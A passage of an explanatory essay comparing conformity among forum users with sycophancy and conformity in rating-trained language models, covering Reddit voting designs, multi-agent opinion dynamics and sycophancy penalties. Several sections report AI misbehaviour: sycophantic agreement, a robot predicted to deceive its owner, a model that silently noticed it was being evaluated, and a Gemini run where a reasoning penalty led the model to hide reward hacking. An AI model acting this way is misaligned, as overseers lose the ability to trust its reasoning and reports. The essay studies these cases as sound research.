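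This is the most direct evidence against the idea that approval training causes group conformity, but it doesn't rule the idea out. Tuning usually includes training to imitate good answers as well as training on preferences. Learning to answer questions properly could greatly reduce conformity while preference training slightly increased it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the same model just before and just after preference training. The four pairs are also small models from 2024, and the comparison included no base versions of the frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested.

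Chen and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction inside Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the components that carry a stated opinion were already present in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect after tuning. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured how strongly these components affected the answer on questions where both versions gave way, not how often each version gave way. Tuning may therefore strengthen a tendency that the base model already has, while also making the model better at suppressing it when appropriate. Like the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, their study doesn't separate preference training from the rest of tuning.

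### Named votes and secret ballots

Asch's participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) compared public and secret voting in six models. They told each model that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana. The model privately preferred one, and the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. One prompt said that everyone would see the model's vote, and another said that the ballot was secret.

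Four of the six models went along with their colleagues more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the public vote, but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models conformed more when their colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting, which is consistent with informational influence.

The difference between public and secret votes resembles compliance, because the audience changed but the information about the fruit stayed the same. But the prompt had assigned the models their preference, so they had no real one to hide. They may have been writing what an employee would plausibly do in that meeting. Human writing contains many examples of employees agreeing with their colleagues before a performance review, so a model could learn to do this without any training on approval. Running the same test on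 base models would help distinguish imitation from a habit learned through preference training.

Bito and colleagues also found that the sentence about a public vote and the sentence about better-informed colleagues shifted one model's internal activity in different directions. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms. This is weak evidence, because two sentences with different meanings would probably shift the activity differently even if neither led to conformity.

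### Groups of model agents

Models increasingly work in groups with other models, which can also change their answers. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that models' opinions shifted substantially when they saw another model's view, and that one model in a pair often influenced the other much more strongly. For example, Qwen 72B influenced Llama 70B more than Llama influenced Qwen. Models that were more certain were not less susceptible, which complicates the finding that a model yields most on the questions it is least sure about.

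De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 copies of the same model, each of which held one of two opinions. At each step, a program picked one agent, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described most of the answers well:

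P = ½ [1 + tanh(c(m + h))]

P is the probability that the agent picks the first opinion. The first opinion's lead, m, is the share of agents who hold it minus the share who hold the second. The model's own leaning towards the first opinion is h, and c is how strongly agents respond to the majority. The tanh function rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose c is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to about 6%. That is less than the 10% who hold the first opinion, so this minority tends to shrink, even though every agent leans towards its view. With a stronger leaning (h = 0.3), the probability would be 12%, and the minority would tend to grow until it became the majority.

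In the experiments, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When about 90% of the agents started with the second opinion, nearly all the groups kept it. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the groups always ended up favouring renewables, whatever the starting split. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck on the opinion they would not choose after an even start for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. They call this misalignment, but the opinion a group would choose after an even start could be the worse of the two.

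A temporary majority can have a lasting effect in such a group. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept its new opinion, because each remaining agent still saw a majority for it.

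## Where human social pressure and training differ

The analogy between forum votes and AI ratings can be written as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Votes reward people for agreeing.
2. People who earn approval by agreeing dissent less.
3. Raters reward models for agreeing.
4. Training makes a model do more of whatever earns a reward.
5. Models trained on ratings therefore learn the same conformity as people on forums.

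The evidence only partly supports each of the four premises. Even if all four were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people and models may agree with different parties and learn to do so in different ways.

### How well the premises hold up

Votes probably reward agreement on many forums. Even on r/unpopularopinion, where the rules asked for the opposite, some members upvoted posts they agreed with. But the large studies of Reddit scores did not record whether each post agreed with its community, so it is unknown how much dissent lowers a post's score.

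The second premise faces a more direct objection, because people on Reddit and on four news sites posted more after a bad reception. This doesn't refute the premise, since they may have avoided the subject that drew the bad reception. The best evidence for the premise is the survey in which members of political subreddits were less willing to share minority views, but it doesn't show that votes caused this.

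Raters reward agreement with the user, but only modestly and not always. In one dataset, they preferred the less agreeable answer when a user made an invalid moral claim. Public reward models also scored corrections higher than agreement on most factual prompts in one test.

Forum voters reward agreement with their own views, while the evidence about the raters whose preferences train AI models mostly concerns agreement with the user, who is usually not the rater. The closest equivalent on a forum would be bystanders upvoting replies that flatter the original poster, which isn't what people usually mean by groupthink.

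The objection to the fourth premise is that a reward is only one of the things that determine what a model learns. The starting model's habits also matter, and so does whether the highest-scoring answers are agreeable. Tuning on Reddit votes in the KARMA experiment did not reliably make models more sycophantic, and the tuned versions of four small models followed a unanimous majority less often than their base versions did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper says that discussion of this question currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

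Despite these objections, if raters consistently prefer answers that agree with a particular party, and the starting model sometimes gives such answers, training will usually make them more common. But calling this "the same conformity" also requires showing that approval changes models in the way it changes people.

### Learning from likes

There is good evidence that approval teaches people much as reward teaches a model. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander et al., 2021) applies a theory from experiments in which an animal can press a lever for food at any time. Animals press faster when food is plentiful, because they miss more food each time they pause. The paper treats posting as pressing the lever and likes as the food.

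In this theory, a person who waits a time t between posts faces two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, and waiting means going without likes. A simple formula with both costs is:

cost = C / t + R × t

C is the effort of posting and R is the average rate at which the person earns likes. The ideal wait, t, is the square root of C / R, so it halves if likes arrive four times as fast.

Lindström and colleagues fitted a learning version of this theory, in which people estimate R from experience, to about 850,000 Instagram posts by 2,039 people. For about 70% of these people, it explained the timing of posts better than a constant posting rate did. People waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly 8 hours less, when their estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. A 1% increase in that rate went with a 0.34% shorter wait, less than the 0.5% that the simple formula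 gives. On three forums with 2,127 people in total, the waits were 8% shorter for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening.

People may get more likes in weeks when they also have more to post, such as holidays, so the researchers ran an experiment. They had 176 participants post memes for 25 minutes and gave them likes that supposedly came from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes (p = 0.013).

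The study by Lindström and colleagues is evidence about how often people post, not about what they say. Someone who shares more garden photographs after earlier ones were well received hasn't conformed. The study also did not test downvotes. Lindström and colleagues cite a finding that people wrote worse posts after a bad reception, which they say learning theory fails to predict.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) is about the content of tweets. A tweet counted as moral outrage if its author reacted to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's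 nomination to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged on average, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

When people's outraged tweets got more likes and shares, they tended to express more outrage the next day they tweeted. The analysis adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how well their other tweets did. The effect was small. If someone who usually got 5 likes and shares per tweet got 10 for expressing outrage, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects could add up over time, or matter more for political leaders, whose feedback can rise by much more than 100%. They also ran two experiments with 240 participants on a simulated Twitter, and report that positive feedback increased later outrage there too.

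People who got more approval for outrage than they had averaged over the previous week expressed more outrage the next day in both samples, but those who got less than usual expressed less only in the Kavanaugh sample. An absence of likes is milder than a downvote, but if people learn mainly from rewards for some posts and not from punishment for others, dissent could fade on a forum where nobody ever downvotes it.

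People also learned by watching others. Those in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, expressed more outrage and responded less to feedback on their own tweets. Brady and colleagues suggest that people rely less on trial and error when they can see what others do. The British Psychological Society's summary, *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, adds that people with politically moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes and shares. Language models have a rough counterpart to each kind of learning. They first learn to imitate what people write, and preference training then rewards some of their answers over others.

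The longer people had been tweeting, the less recent feedback changed their behaviour. Similarly, tuning changes a language model little once it almost always gives the same answer, although the mathematical reason for this may be unrelated to why experienced users settle into habits.

None of this research measured dissent. Someone who attacks the other side in front of like-minded followers is agreeing with those followers, and their likes teach that person to do so more forcefully. More outrage online also does not mean that people feel more of it. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular messages, and found that observers consistently overestimated it. The similarity between people and models is therefore clearest in what they express. In both cases, approval makes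 an expression more common even if nobody decides to conform.

### Caring about approval when nobody is watching

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that people have a kind of reward that ordinary AI training lacks. Byrnes says the human brain has an innate reward system that makes pain bad and food good when we are hungry. One part of it, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when another person seems pleased with us and bad when they seem displeased. The effect is strongest when we and the other person are paying attention to each other and that person is a friend or someone we admire.

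The brain then generalises from real encounters to imagined ones. Picturing how a friend would react produces a faint version of the same feeling. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the result is what we call pride. A cyclist whose friends all support helmets may feel slightly pleased with themselves for wearing one on an empty road, and slightly ashamed of a passing doubt about helmet laws, even though nobody has approved or disapproved of either.

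According to Byrnes, social approval also shapes which of their own desires people endorse. Someone who enjoys both reading and solitary walks, and whose friends admire readers, will tend to see reading as what they truly want and the walks as a distraction. If the friends admired walkers, it would be the other way round. Approval can therefore change what people want to believe and want to be, as well as what they go along with in public.

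Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it following a rule. He predicts that the robot would come to want its owner to notice it following rules, rather than become proud of following them, and that it would deceive the owner when that worked better. The owner can reward only what they see, whereas Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts, including thoughts about how they would look to others.

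The reward models in preference training receive only the prompt and the answer. They therefore give the same score to an answer that agrees with the user whether the user's argument changed the assessment of the model being trained or that model agreed only to please the user. If Byrnes is right, group approval can produce both compliance and acceptance in people, but ratings alone would produce something closer to compliance in a model.

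Approval Reward can explain some dissent as well. People care most about the opinions of those they admire, so a thirteen-year-old may copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore adults. A helmet sceptic who scores −12 among strangers may be picturing a favourite writer's approval. Byrnes lists several reasons disapproval may not hurt: people may not pay attention to the critics, may see them as enemies or as unimportant, or may wrongly believe that the critics approve. Preference training gives the model no such filter, so the raters' preferences all count unless the developer leaves some out.

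Byrnes makes an exception for language models, which get much of their behaviour by imitating text written by people who had Approval Reward. A model may therefore write as an approval-seeking person would, even before any rater has judged its answers. This fits the experiment in which most models conformed more in a public vote than in a secret one, and it may also explain why base models conform at all. If imitation is the main source, some of the conformity that people blame on ratings came from the training text. Researchers disagree about whether the imitated behaviour would last as models become more capable, and Byrnes takes no side.

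Byrnes's account relies on groups of neurons that are still hypothetical, and some readers think the concept explains too much. For example, Byrnes uses it to explain why people save up for a car, saying that they feel proud as soon as they start saving. One reader objected that it isn't clear what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. Another asked why anyone would punish rule-breakers in a group where nobody already did, since doing so would not yet signal anything admirable. Byrnes replied that anger might begin in ordinary conflicts of interest, and that people would then learn to read it as a sign of what the angry person values.

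A more serious objection is that people may behave well in private only because they can never quite rule out discovery. Byrnes takes this seriously, reporting that the temptation to lie brings up an image of getting caught. If everyone is like this, a person differs from the rewarded robot only in degree. Byrnes replies, also from introspection, that the fear of being caught in a lie is there even when the other person wouldn't much mind, while open disagreement causes hardly any discomfort as long as Byrnes is confident of being right. On this view, people are trying to live up to a self-image as an honest person, which can make dissent easier. But one person's introspection is weak evidence, and Byrnes admits to being more scrupulous than average.

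The prediction about the robot is also open to doubt. A robot that follows the rule only when its owner is watching earns the same reward as one that always follows it, so the reward favours neither the deceptive robot nor the honest one. Which one results depends on how the robot generalises from its training and what it was like beforehand. A chatbot tuned on ratings may just have a tendency to write certain kinds of answer, without any wish to be noticed.

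### Expecting disapproval and avoiding it

People silence themselves based on the reaction they predict, so a forum can deter dissent without a single downvote. Preference training, by contrast, scores only answers the model has written, so the model has to write a dissenting answer before training can discourage it.

The difference is only partial, because training on one subject can affect others. If raters mark down blunt corrections about diet, the model may also become less blunt about tax. A finished model can also react to an audience that the prompt describes, as most models did in the public vote.

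Forum members can post an unpopular opinion somewhere friendlier, as a few participants in the survey of political subreddits would have done. A model can't choose its raters or users, and if training has made it sycophantic, it changes the opinion to suit them.

A model also has to respond when its turn comes, as Asch's students did. It can decline to answer or be noncommittal, but raters score those responses too, and if they prefer evasion on sensitive subjects, training will produce more of it. Researchers can count evasive answers, unlike the comments that forum members decide not to write.

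Reputation has no close equivalent in training. A comment that scores −12 barely affects a forum member with 20,000 karma. A reward applies to a single answer, so the model doesn't build up approval that could offset a low reward for a later unpopular opinion.

Forum members can also argue about the standard that others apply to them. The talk *Alignment is social* argues that societies bring people into line through shared judgments about which behaviour is acceptable, reached through informal and formal institutions, rather than by giving everyone the same or average preferences. A small example is the etiquette that members shouldn't downvote a comment merely for disagreeing. A dissenter can appeal to this rule, and others may concede the point. In training, the model receives a number as its reward, without a rule that it could dispute.

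The largest practical difference is that preference training adjusts a single set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), which affects everyone who uses that version of the model. When downvotes discourage one forum member, the others keep their views and may still speak. If a cycling forum has 50 opponents of helmet laws, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting in a given thread, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Everyone who reads the thread can then see the objection. If a chatbot raises the same objection in 5% of its answers, 95% of users don't see it, because each user sees only their own answer.

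The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest. Forum members influence one another, so their decisions to stay silent aren't independent, and if one member does object, ranking may bury the post. A chatbot user can also ask for the case against helmet laws.

People and models also recover from conformity differently. A forum member who has gone quiet may start dissenting again at any time because they still hold their view. Kuran thought this happened in the revolutions of 1989. A model's weights do not revert on their own, but a developer can restore an earlier version for all users at once, as OpenAI did within days of releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A moderator has no equivalent way to restore a community that has lost its dissenters.

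### Whether a model has a view to withhold

The terms self-silencing and preference falsification apply only when a speaker has a view that differs from what they say. Researchers can ask people in private what they think, but whether a language model has such a view depends on what counts as having one.

One could treat a model's answer in a fresh conversation, before the user offers an opinion, as its private preference in Kuran's sense. By this standard, sycophantic models routinely falsify their preferences. But outside approval has already influenced that first answer, because ratings shaped the model. One could use the untuned model's answer instead, but that model is in effect a different speaker, and its answers reflect its training text.

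A stricter test would require the original answer to persist inside the model while it writes the agreeable one. The research that traced sycophantic agreement through Llama 3.1 8B explains how the user's opinion enters the model's processing, but not whether the original answer persists alongside it.

Other research shows that a model's internal activity can contain information that its text leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description. A description that omits something important should produce a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions.

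Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", and the researchers corroborated the findings with other methods. Such cross-checking is essential because the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions. Recognising a test is different from disagreeing with a user, but the finding matters for Byrnes's prediction because a model cannot behave well only when watched unless it can tell when someone is watching.

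Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a similar gap between internal activity and behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut that satisfies the grader but defeats the purpose of the task, such as finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect it as the model works.

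Researchers could test directly for a withheld view by training a probe on neutral questions to read which answer the model is about to give, then applying it while the model agrees with a mistaken user. The agreement would resemble compliance if the probe still found the model's original answer, and would look more like acceptance if it found the user's. The probe alone wouldn't be enough, because a model needs to represent both answers to follow the conversation. Researchers would also have to strengthen the original answer's signal and check whether the model went back to that answer.

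### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their working before they answer, and safety researchers read it to see how a model reached its conclusion. This working may not reveal a private view, because it can be incomplete, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports. Training can make it even less complete by penalising what it contains.

In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

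During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the shortcuts did not become rarer. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

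The 61% figure can make the model seem more secretive than it became. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, but the number it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, apparently in fewer words.

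As with self-censorship, people's disapproval reduced talk about something without reducing the thing itself. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, just as someone who read only the posts on a hostile forum might think its members had come to agree. But the penalty applied to the model's reasoning, which is more like a diary than a public post. A developer can train on that reasoning, whereas forum voters can't downvote what members think.

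People who self-silence withhold an opinion, whereas the model left out a description of its own conduct. Self-silencing also involves expecting disapproval, and Google's figures don't show that the model predicted a penalty and chose to avoid it. Training may simply have made reasoning that mentioned shortcuts less likely, because such reasoning tended to lose reward. Similarly, if a forum banned everyone who admitted to cycling without a helmet, admissions would become rare even if none of the remaining members had learned to hide anything.

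It is also uncertain whether, in the silent cases, the model registered that it was taking a shortcut and left this out, or took the shortcut without registering it as one. Probes like Goodfire's could help to distinguish these possibilities. If the internal signal were as strong when the model didn't mention the shortcut as when it did, "self-censorship" would be a reasonable name for the behaviour, though training could still have produced it without the model ever expecting anyone to disapprove.

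## Voting and training designs that leave room for dissent

Changing how approval works can show whether approval was causing conformity. If a forum hides its downvote button and members then post more unpopular opinions, downvotes were probably holding those opinions back, provided nothing else changed. Developers can isolate the effect of a single setting by training two copies of a model that differ only in that setting. Forum comparisons are harder to interpret because moderators usually change the rules for everybody at once and for a reason. Most also measure how much people write, or in what tone, rather than whether they dissent.

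### Political forums with and without votes

For years, moderators on Reddit could hide the vote buttons in their subreddit by editing its page style. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, used these changes to compare political discussions with different vote buttons. They collected 155 million comments posted between 2010 and 2018 in 55 political subreddits, nine of which changed their buttons during that period.

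Two people labelled 4,500 comments for features such as emotional language and factual argument, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. The researchers combined the features into deliberative, civic and demagogic scores. Deliberative comments give facts and structured reasons, civic comments speak for a group and call for a particular action, and demagogic comments are emotional and make unsupported claims. The researchers then compared each subreddit that changed its buttons with a similar one that didn't, before and after the change.

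| Change | Subreddits | Deliberative and civic scores | Demagogic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both votes to upvotes only | 7 | Rose | Fell |
| Upvotes only to no votes | 6 | Fell | Rose |
| Both votes to no votes | 2 | Fell | Rose |

Discussion was most demagogic with no votes and least demagogic with upvotes only, but the raw changes were modest. On r/Conservative, demagogic arguments rose from 13% with upvotes only to 16% with no votes. On r/politics, factual and structured arguments rose from 47% to 49% when the downvote button disappeared.

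The buttons may not have caused these changes, because moderators chose when to alter the buttons. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues argue that moderators were reacting to misuse of the buttons rather than to the style of political discussion. They also adjusted for the year, each subreddit's rules and how deep in a thread a comment appeared. Even so, they describe their results as mainly observational.

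Yarosh and two colleagues (2017) give a reason for that caution in their analysis of how eight subreddits debated hiding downvotes. Some communities hid them because members were downvoting opinions they disliked, and some meant the change to be temporary, for instance after an influx of new members. A quarrel over voting or a wave of newcomers could change how people argue even if the voting buttons stayed the same. Members could still downvote with keyboard shortcuts or on their phones, so a subreddit with "no votes" had fewer votes, from a different mix of people.

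The scores are also a poor measure of dissent. The researchers had a label for counterarguments, the feature closest to dissent, but did not include it in the scores they compared. A subreddit whose members all agreed and cited good sources would score as highly deliberative.

### Hiding downvotes or scores

Studies of removing downvotes disagree even on whether people then write more. An anonymous draft, *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, covers 21 subreddits before and after their moderators hid the button. Posts received 24% fewer comments after the change, and the comments were slightly less negative and slightly less positive. Its authors had expected more comments, and more negative ones, because people who could no longer downvote would object in words. To explain the drop, they suggest that posts look less controversial without downvotes, and that controversy attracts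 discussion.

In *Haters Gonna Hate?*, Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues (2020) found that posts and replies both increased after a forum removed downvotes. The replies covered a wider range of topics, but their average sentiment did not change significantly. Yu and colleagues (2026), however, found that a restaurant review platform received fewer reviews after it disabled downvotes, mostly because long-standing reviewers posted less. Review quality improved, mainly among reviewers with few followers. Yu and colleagues suggest that some reviewers found the change unfair and that those who stayed were trying to stand out.

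People did not seem to replace their downvotes with hostile replies in either forum study. That is good for civility, but it also suggests that much of the disagreement they used to express by downvoting went unexpressed. Hiding the button may spare dissenters the downvotes that deter them, but it may also take away an easy, anonymous way for them to object.

A field experiment on r/politics came closer to a proper test, because it hid the downvote button at random. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite its finding that, when downvotes were hidden, a larger share of commenters were people who had not commented there before. This is the most relevant result for self-silencing, since downvotes might have deterred these people. But in *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, readers pointed out that the treatment missed more than half of the subreddit's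 users, who were on mobile devices and still had the button, and that the researchers said they had too little data for firm conclusions.

Appeals to norms of civil discussion don't seem to be enough to get quiet people to speak. *Inequalities in online discourse*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a Reddit experiment in which such appeals did not draw out the silent majority. The discussions were not very toxic to begin with, so the appeals had little to improve.

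Sites can also keep votes but hide the scores for a while, so that early votes can't sway later voters. In 2013, Reddit began letting moderators hide comment scores for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 68 matched subreddits about software and data science, some with visible scores and some with hidden ones. Those with hidden scores had more contributions, both good and bad, but fewer that took real effort, such as comments containing code. If hiding scores prevents herding, it should shift attention away from early comments, but there was little sign that it did. Moderators had again chosen the setting, and programming questions seldom have a dissenting minority.

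### Separate votes for quality and agreement

In 2022, LessWrong and the EA Forum each added a second vote to comments. Readers use the first vote to rate whether a comment is a good contribution, and it counts toward karma and ranking. They use the second to show whether they agree with the comment, and it affects neither. On a cycling forum with this system, a careful comment against helmet laws might have a score of +25 and an agreement total of −18. With a single vote, a reader who admired the argument but rejected its conclusion could not express both opinions.

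This design protects dissent only if voters judge a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an EA Forum post from the year the feature arrived, found that the two totals were strongly related. This could be because members still upvote what they agree with, because good comments tend to be right, or, as one reader suggested, because comments with more readers collect more votes of both kinds. Another reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement all defended people, mostly the movement's leaders, against questioning or criticism. Since members with more karma have stronger votes, a high agreement total doesn't necessarily mean that many people agreed.

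The EA Forum had planned a trial of the second vote in which authors could opt in, but the trial went slowly, and the forum switched the vote on for all new comment threads. That left no comparison group to show whether dissenting comments now score better than they would have without it. A forum could test this by turning the second vote on for randomly chosen threads and checking whether comments that most readers disagree with get higher scores for quality in those threads than in the others.

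Two votes also take more effort than one, and some members disliked the result. One LessWrong member found seeing a positive score beside a negative agreement total so confusing and painful that they wanted to stop commenting. Another argued that agreement should affect ranking, because they would rather recommend comments they think are true. An agreement total also shows later readers the majority's view more clearly than a single score does, so it could increase informational influence even as it protects the dissenter's karma.

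### Approval from both sides

A forum can also reward comments for appealing to people who usually disagree. *Experiment changing minds vs preaching to the choir*, a LessWrong post, proposed a voting system that would motivate people to persuade the other side instead of their own supporters. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a related method called bridging-based ranking. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings approve of it.

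A simplified version of the formula is:

approval = a + b × s

Here s is a rater's position on a scale that the software works out from past ratings, and b is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The software ranks notes by a, the remaining approval, which a note earns regardless of side. The full formula also adjusts for people who rate everything generously.

Suppose a cycling forum with 70 supporters of helmet laws (s = +1) and 30 opponents (s = −1) ranked comments this way. Then a is halfway between the two groups' approval rates.

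| Comment | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Total approvals | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only selfish people oppose helmet laws" | 65 | 3 | 68 | 51% |
| "Helmet laws prevent injuries but put some people off cycling" | 40 | 20 | 60 | 62% |
| "Helmet laws should go" | 7 | 30 | 37 | 55% |

A plain count ranks the insult first and the call for repeal last. Bridging ranks the balanced comment first and the insult last, and it moves the call for repeal up to second because the formula gives the 30 opponents as much weight as the 70 supporters.

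Bridging therefore removes the majority's advantage in numbers, but it rewards common ground most. If the forum showed only comments that scored above 60%, the call for repeal would disappear along with the insult. To be seen, a dissenter would have to win over more of the majority, perhaps with a better argument or a softer conclusion. The method also keeps a correct note hidden if one side refuses to approve it.

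### A penalty for agreeing with mistaken users

A developer who wants a less sycophantic model can subtract points from answers that agree with a mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest deduction, λ (lambda), that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the weight e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. If the reward already favours correction, λ is 0 and training is unchanged.

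Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, β is 2 and every correcting answer has a reward of 0. Half of the agreeing answers are clumsy and also have a reward of 0, and the other half are charming and have a reward of 1. Then m₀ is 1 and m₁ is (1 + e²)/2, or about 4.19. Without a penalty, agreement would rise to 51%. The average reward gap is 0.5, but if we subtracted 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing answer, agreement would still rise to 28%, because tuning makes the charming answers more common. The formula gives λ = 0.72, which keeps agreement at 20%.

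The deduction doesn't change the reward's other effects. Training still favors charming answers over clumsy ones among those that agree with the user, and better corrections over worse ones. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this deduction stays closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced. But the deduction doesn't remove the sycophancy that the starting model already had.

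Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also describe a single penalty that holds average sycophancy steady. It can then rise on some questions if it falls on others. For example, two equally common prompts might both start at 20% agreement, with β at 2 and a reward that favours agreement by 0.5 on the first and correction by 0.5 on the second. A shared penalty of about 0.15 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 34% on the first prompt and falls to 6% on the second.

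Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy. It is still an open question whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

Penalizing agreement also depends on a reliable way to detect it, such as an AI judge or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Users often only hint at their opinions, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. A model trained with this penalty may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing the user's view in words the detector misses.

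The developer must also know when the user is wrong. Suppose a penalty of 0.5 applied whether the user was right or wrong, and a model initially agreed with correct users 90% of the time. With β at 2 and nothing else changing its behavior, its agreement with them would fall to 77%, so it would contradict or fail to confirm almost a quarter of correct claims. Results from 2026 suggest that this problem occurs in practice, although they come from other methods. Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly more discouraging as its sycophancy fell, and in Hussain and Nielbo's tests, models told to stand firm also resisted groups that were right.

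An agreement penalty reduces flattery but does not protect minority views. When a user asks a neutral question, there is no agreement to penalise, and with β at 5 a 70–30 split among raters still leads the model to give the majority view 98.6% of the time. The penalty can even work against a minority if the people who label the training prompts treat an unpopular opinion as a mistake, because the model then learns not to agree with anyone who holds it.

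### Changing who rates

If the untested author-coupling conjecture is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having strangers, rather than the people who wrote the prompts, rate the answers. However, strangers are worse at judging whether an answer solved the user's problem.

Using strangers as raters may replace one kind of conformity with another. Suppose opponents of helmet laws rate the answers to their own questions, and 80% of them prefer an answer that opposes the laws. An evenly balanced model tuned with β at 5 would give them that answer 99.9% of the time. If a mixed panel rated the same answers and 70% preferred one supporting the laws, the model would give the opposing answer only 1.4% of the time. The first model may be flattering its users, but the second almost never expresses the minority view, even to people who hold it. Separating raters from authors therefore does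 not help dissent unless the developer also changes how the ratings are combined.

### Keeping groups of raters apart

One way to change this is to estimate a separate reward for each group of raters. Suppose supporters of helmet laws give a one-sided answer in favour of the laws a reward of 3 and opponents give it −2, while both groups give a balanced answer that sets out both cases a reward of 1. If 70% of raters are supporters, the one-sided answer has an average reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for the balanced answer. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would, after tuning with β at 5, give the one-sided answer 92% of the time. If the developer instead scores each answer by the reward from the group that likes it least, the balanced answer scores 1 and the one-sided answer scores −2, so the model would give the balanced answer almost every time.

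This is close to bridging and has similar drawbacks. A very small group gets as much say as a very large one, so a few people with a dangerous misconception could block a correct answer. Grouping people by age or nationality may miss the disagreement that matters, since people of the same age can hold opposite views on helmets. The method also assumes that a point of reward means the same thing in both groups, and people's choices between answers can't show whether it does.

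Developers can also record disagreement without naming groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number, with a wide range when raters are likely to disagree. In their tests, using the low end of the range made a model less vulnerable to jailbreaks. For opinions, developers could use wide ranges to find questions that need an answer covering several positions. The range doesn't show what those positions are, or whether raters disagree because their values conflict or because many of them get the question wrong.

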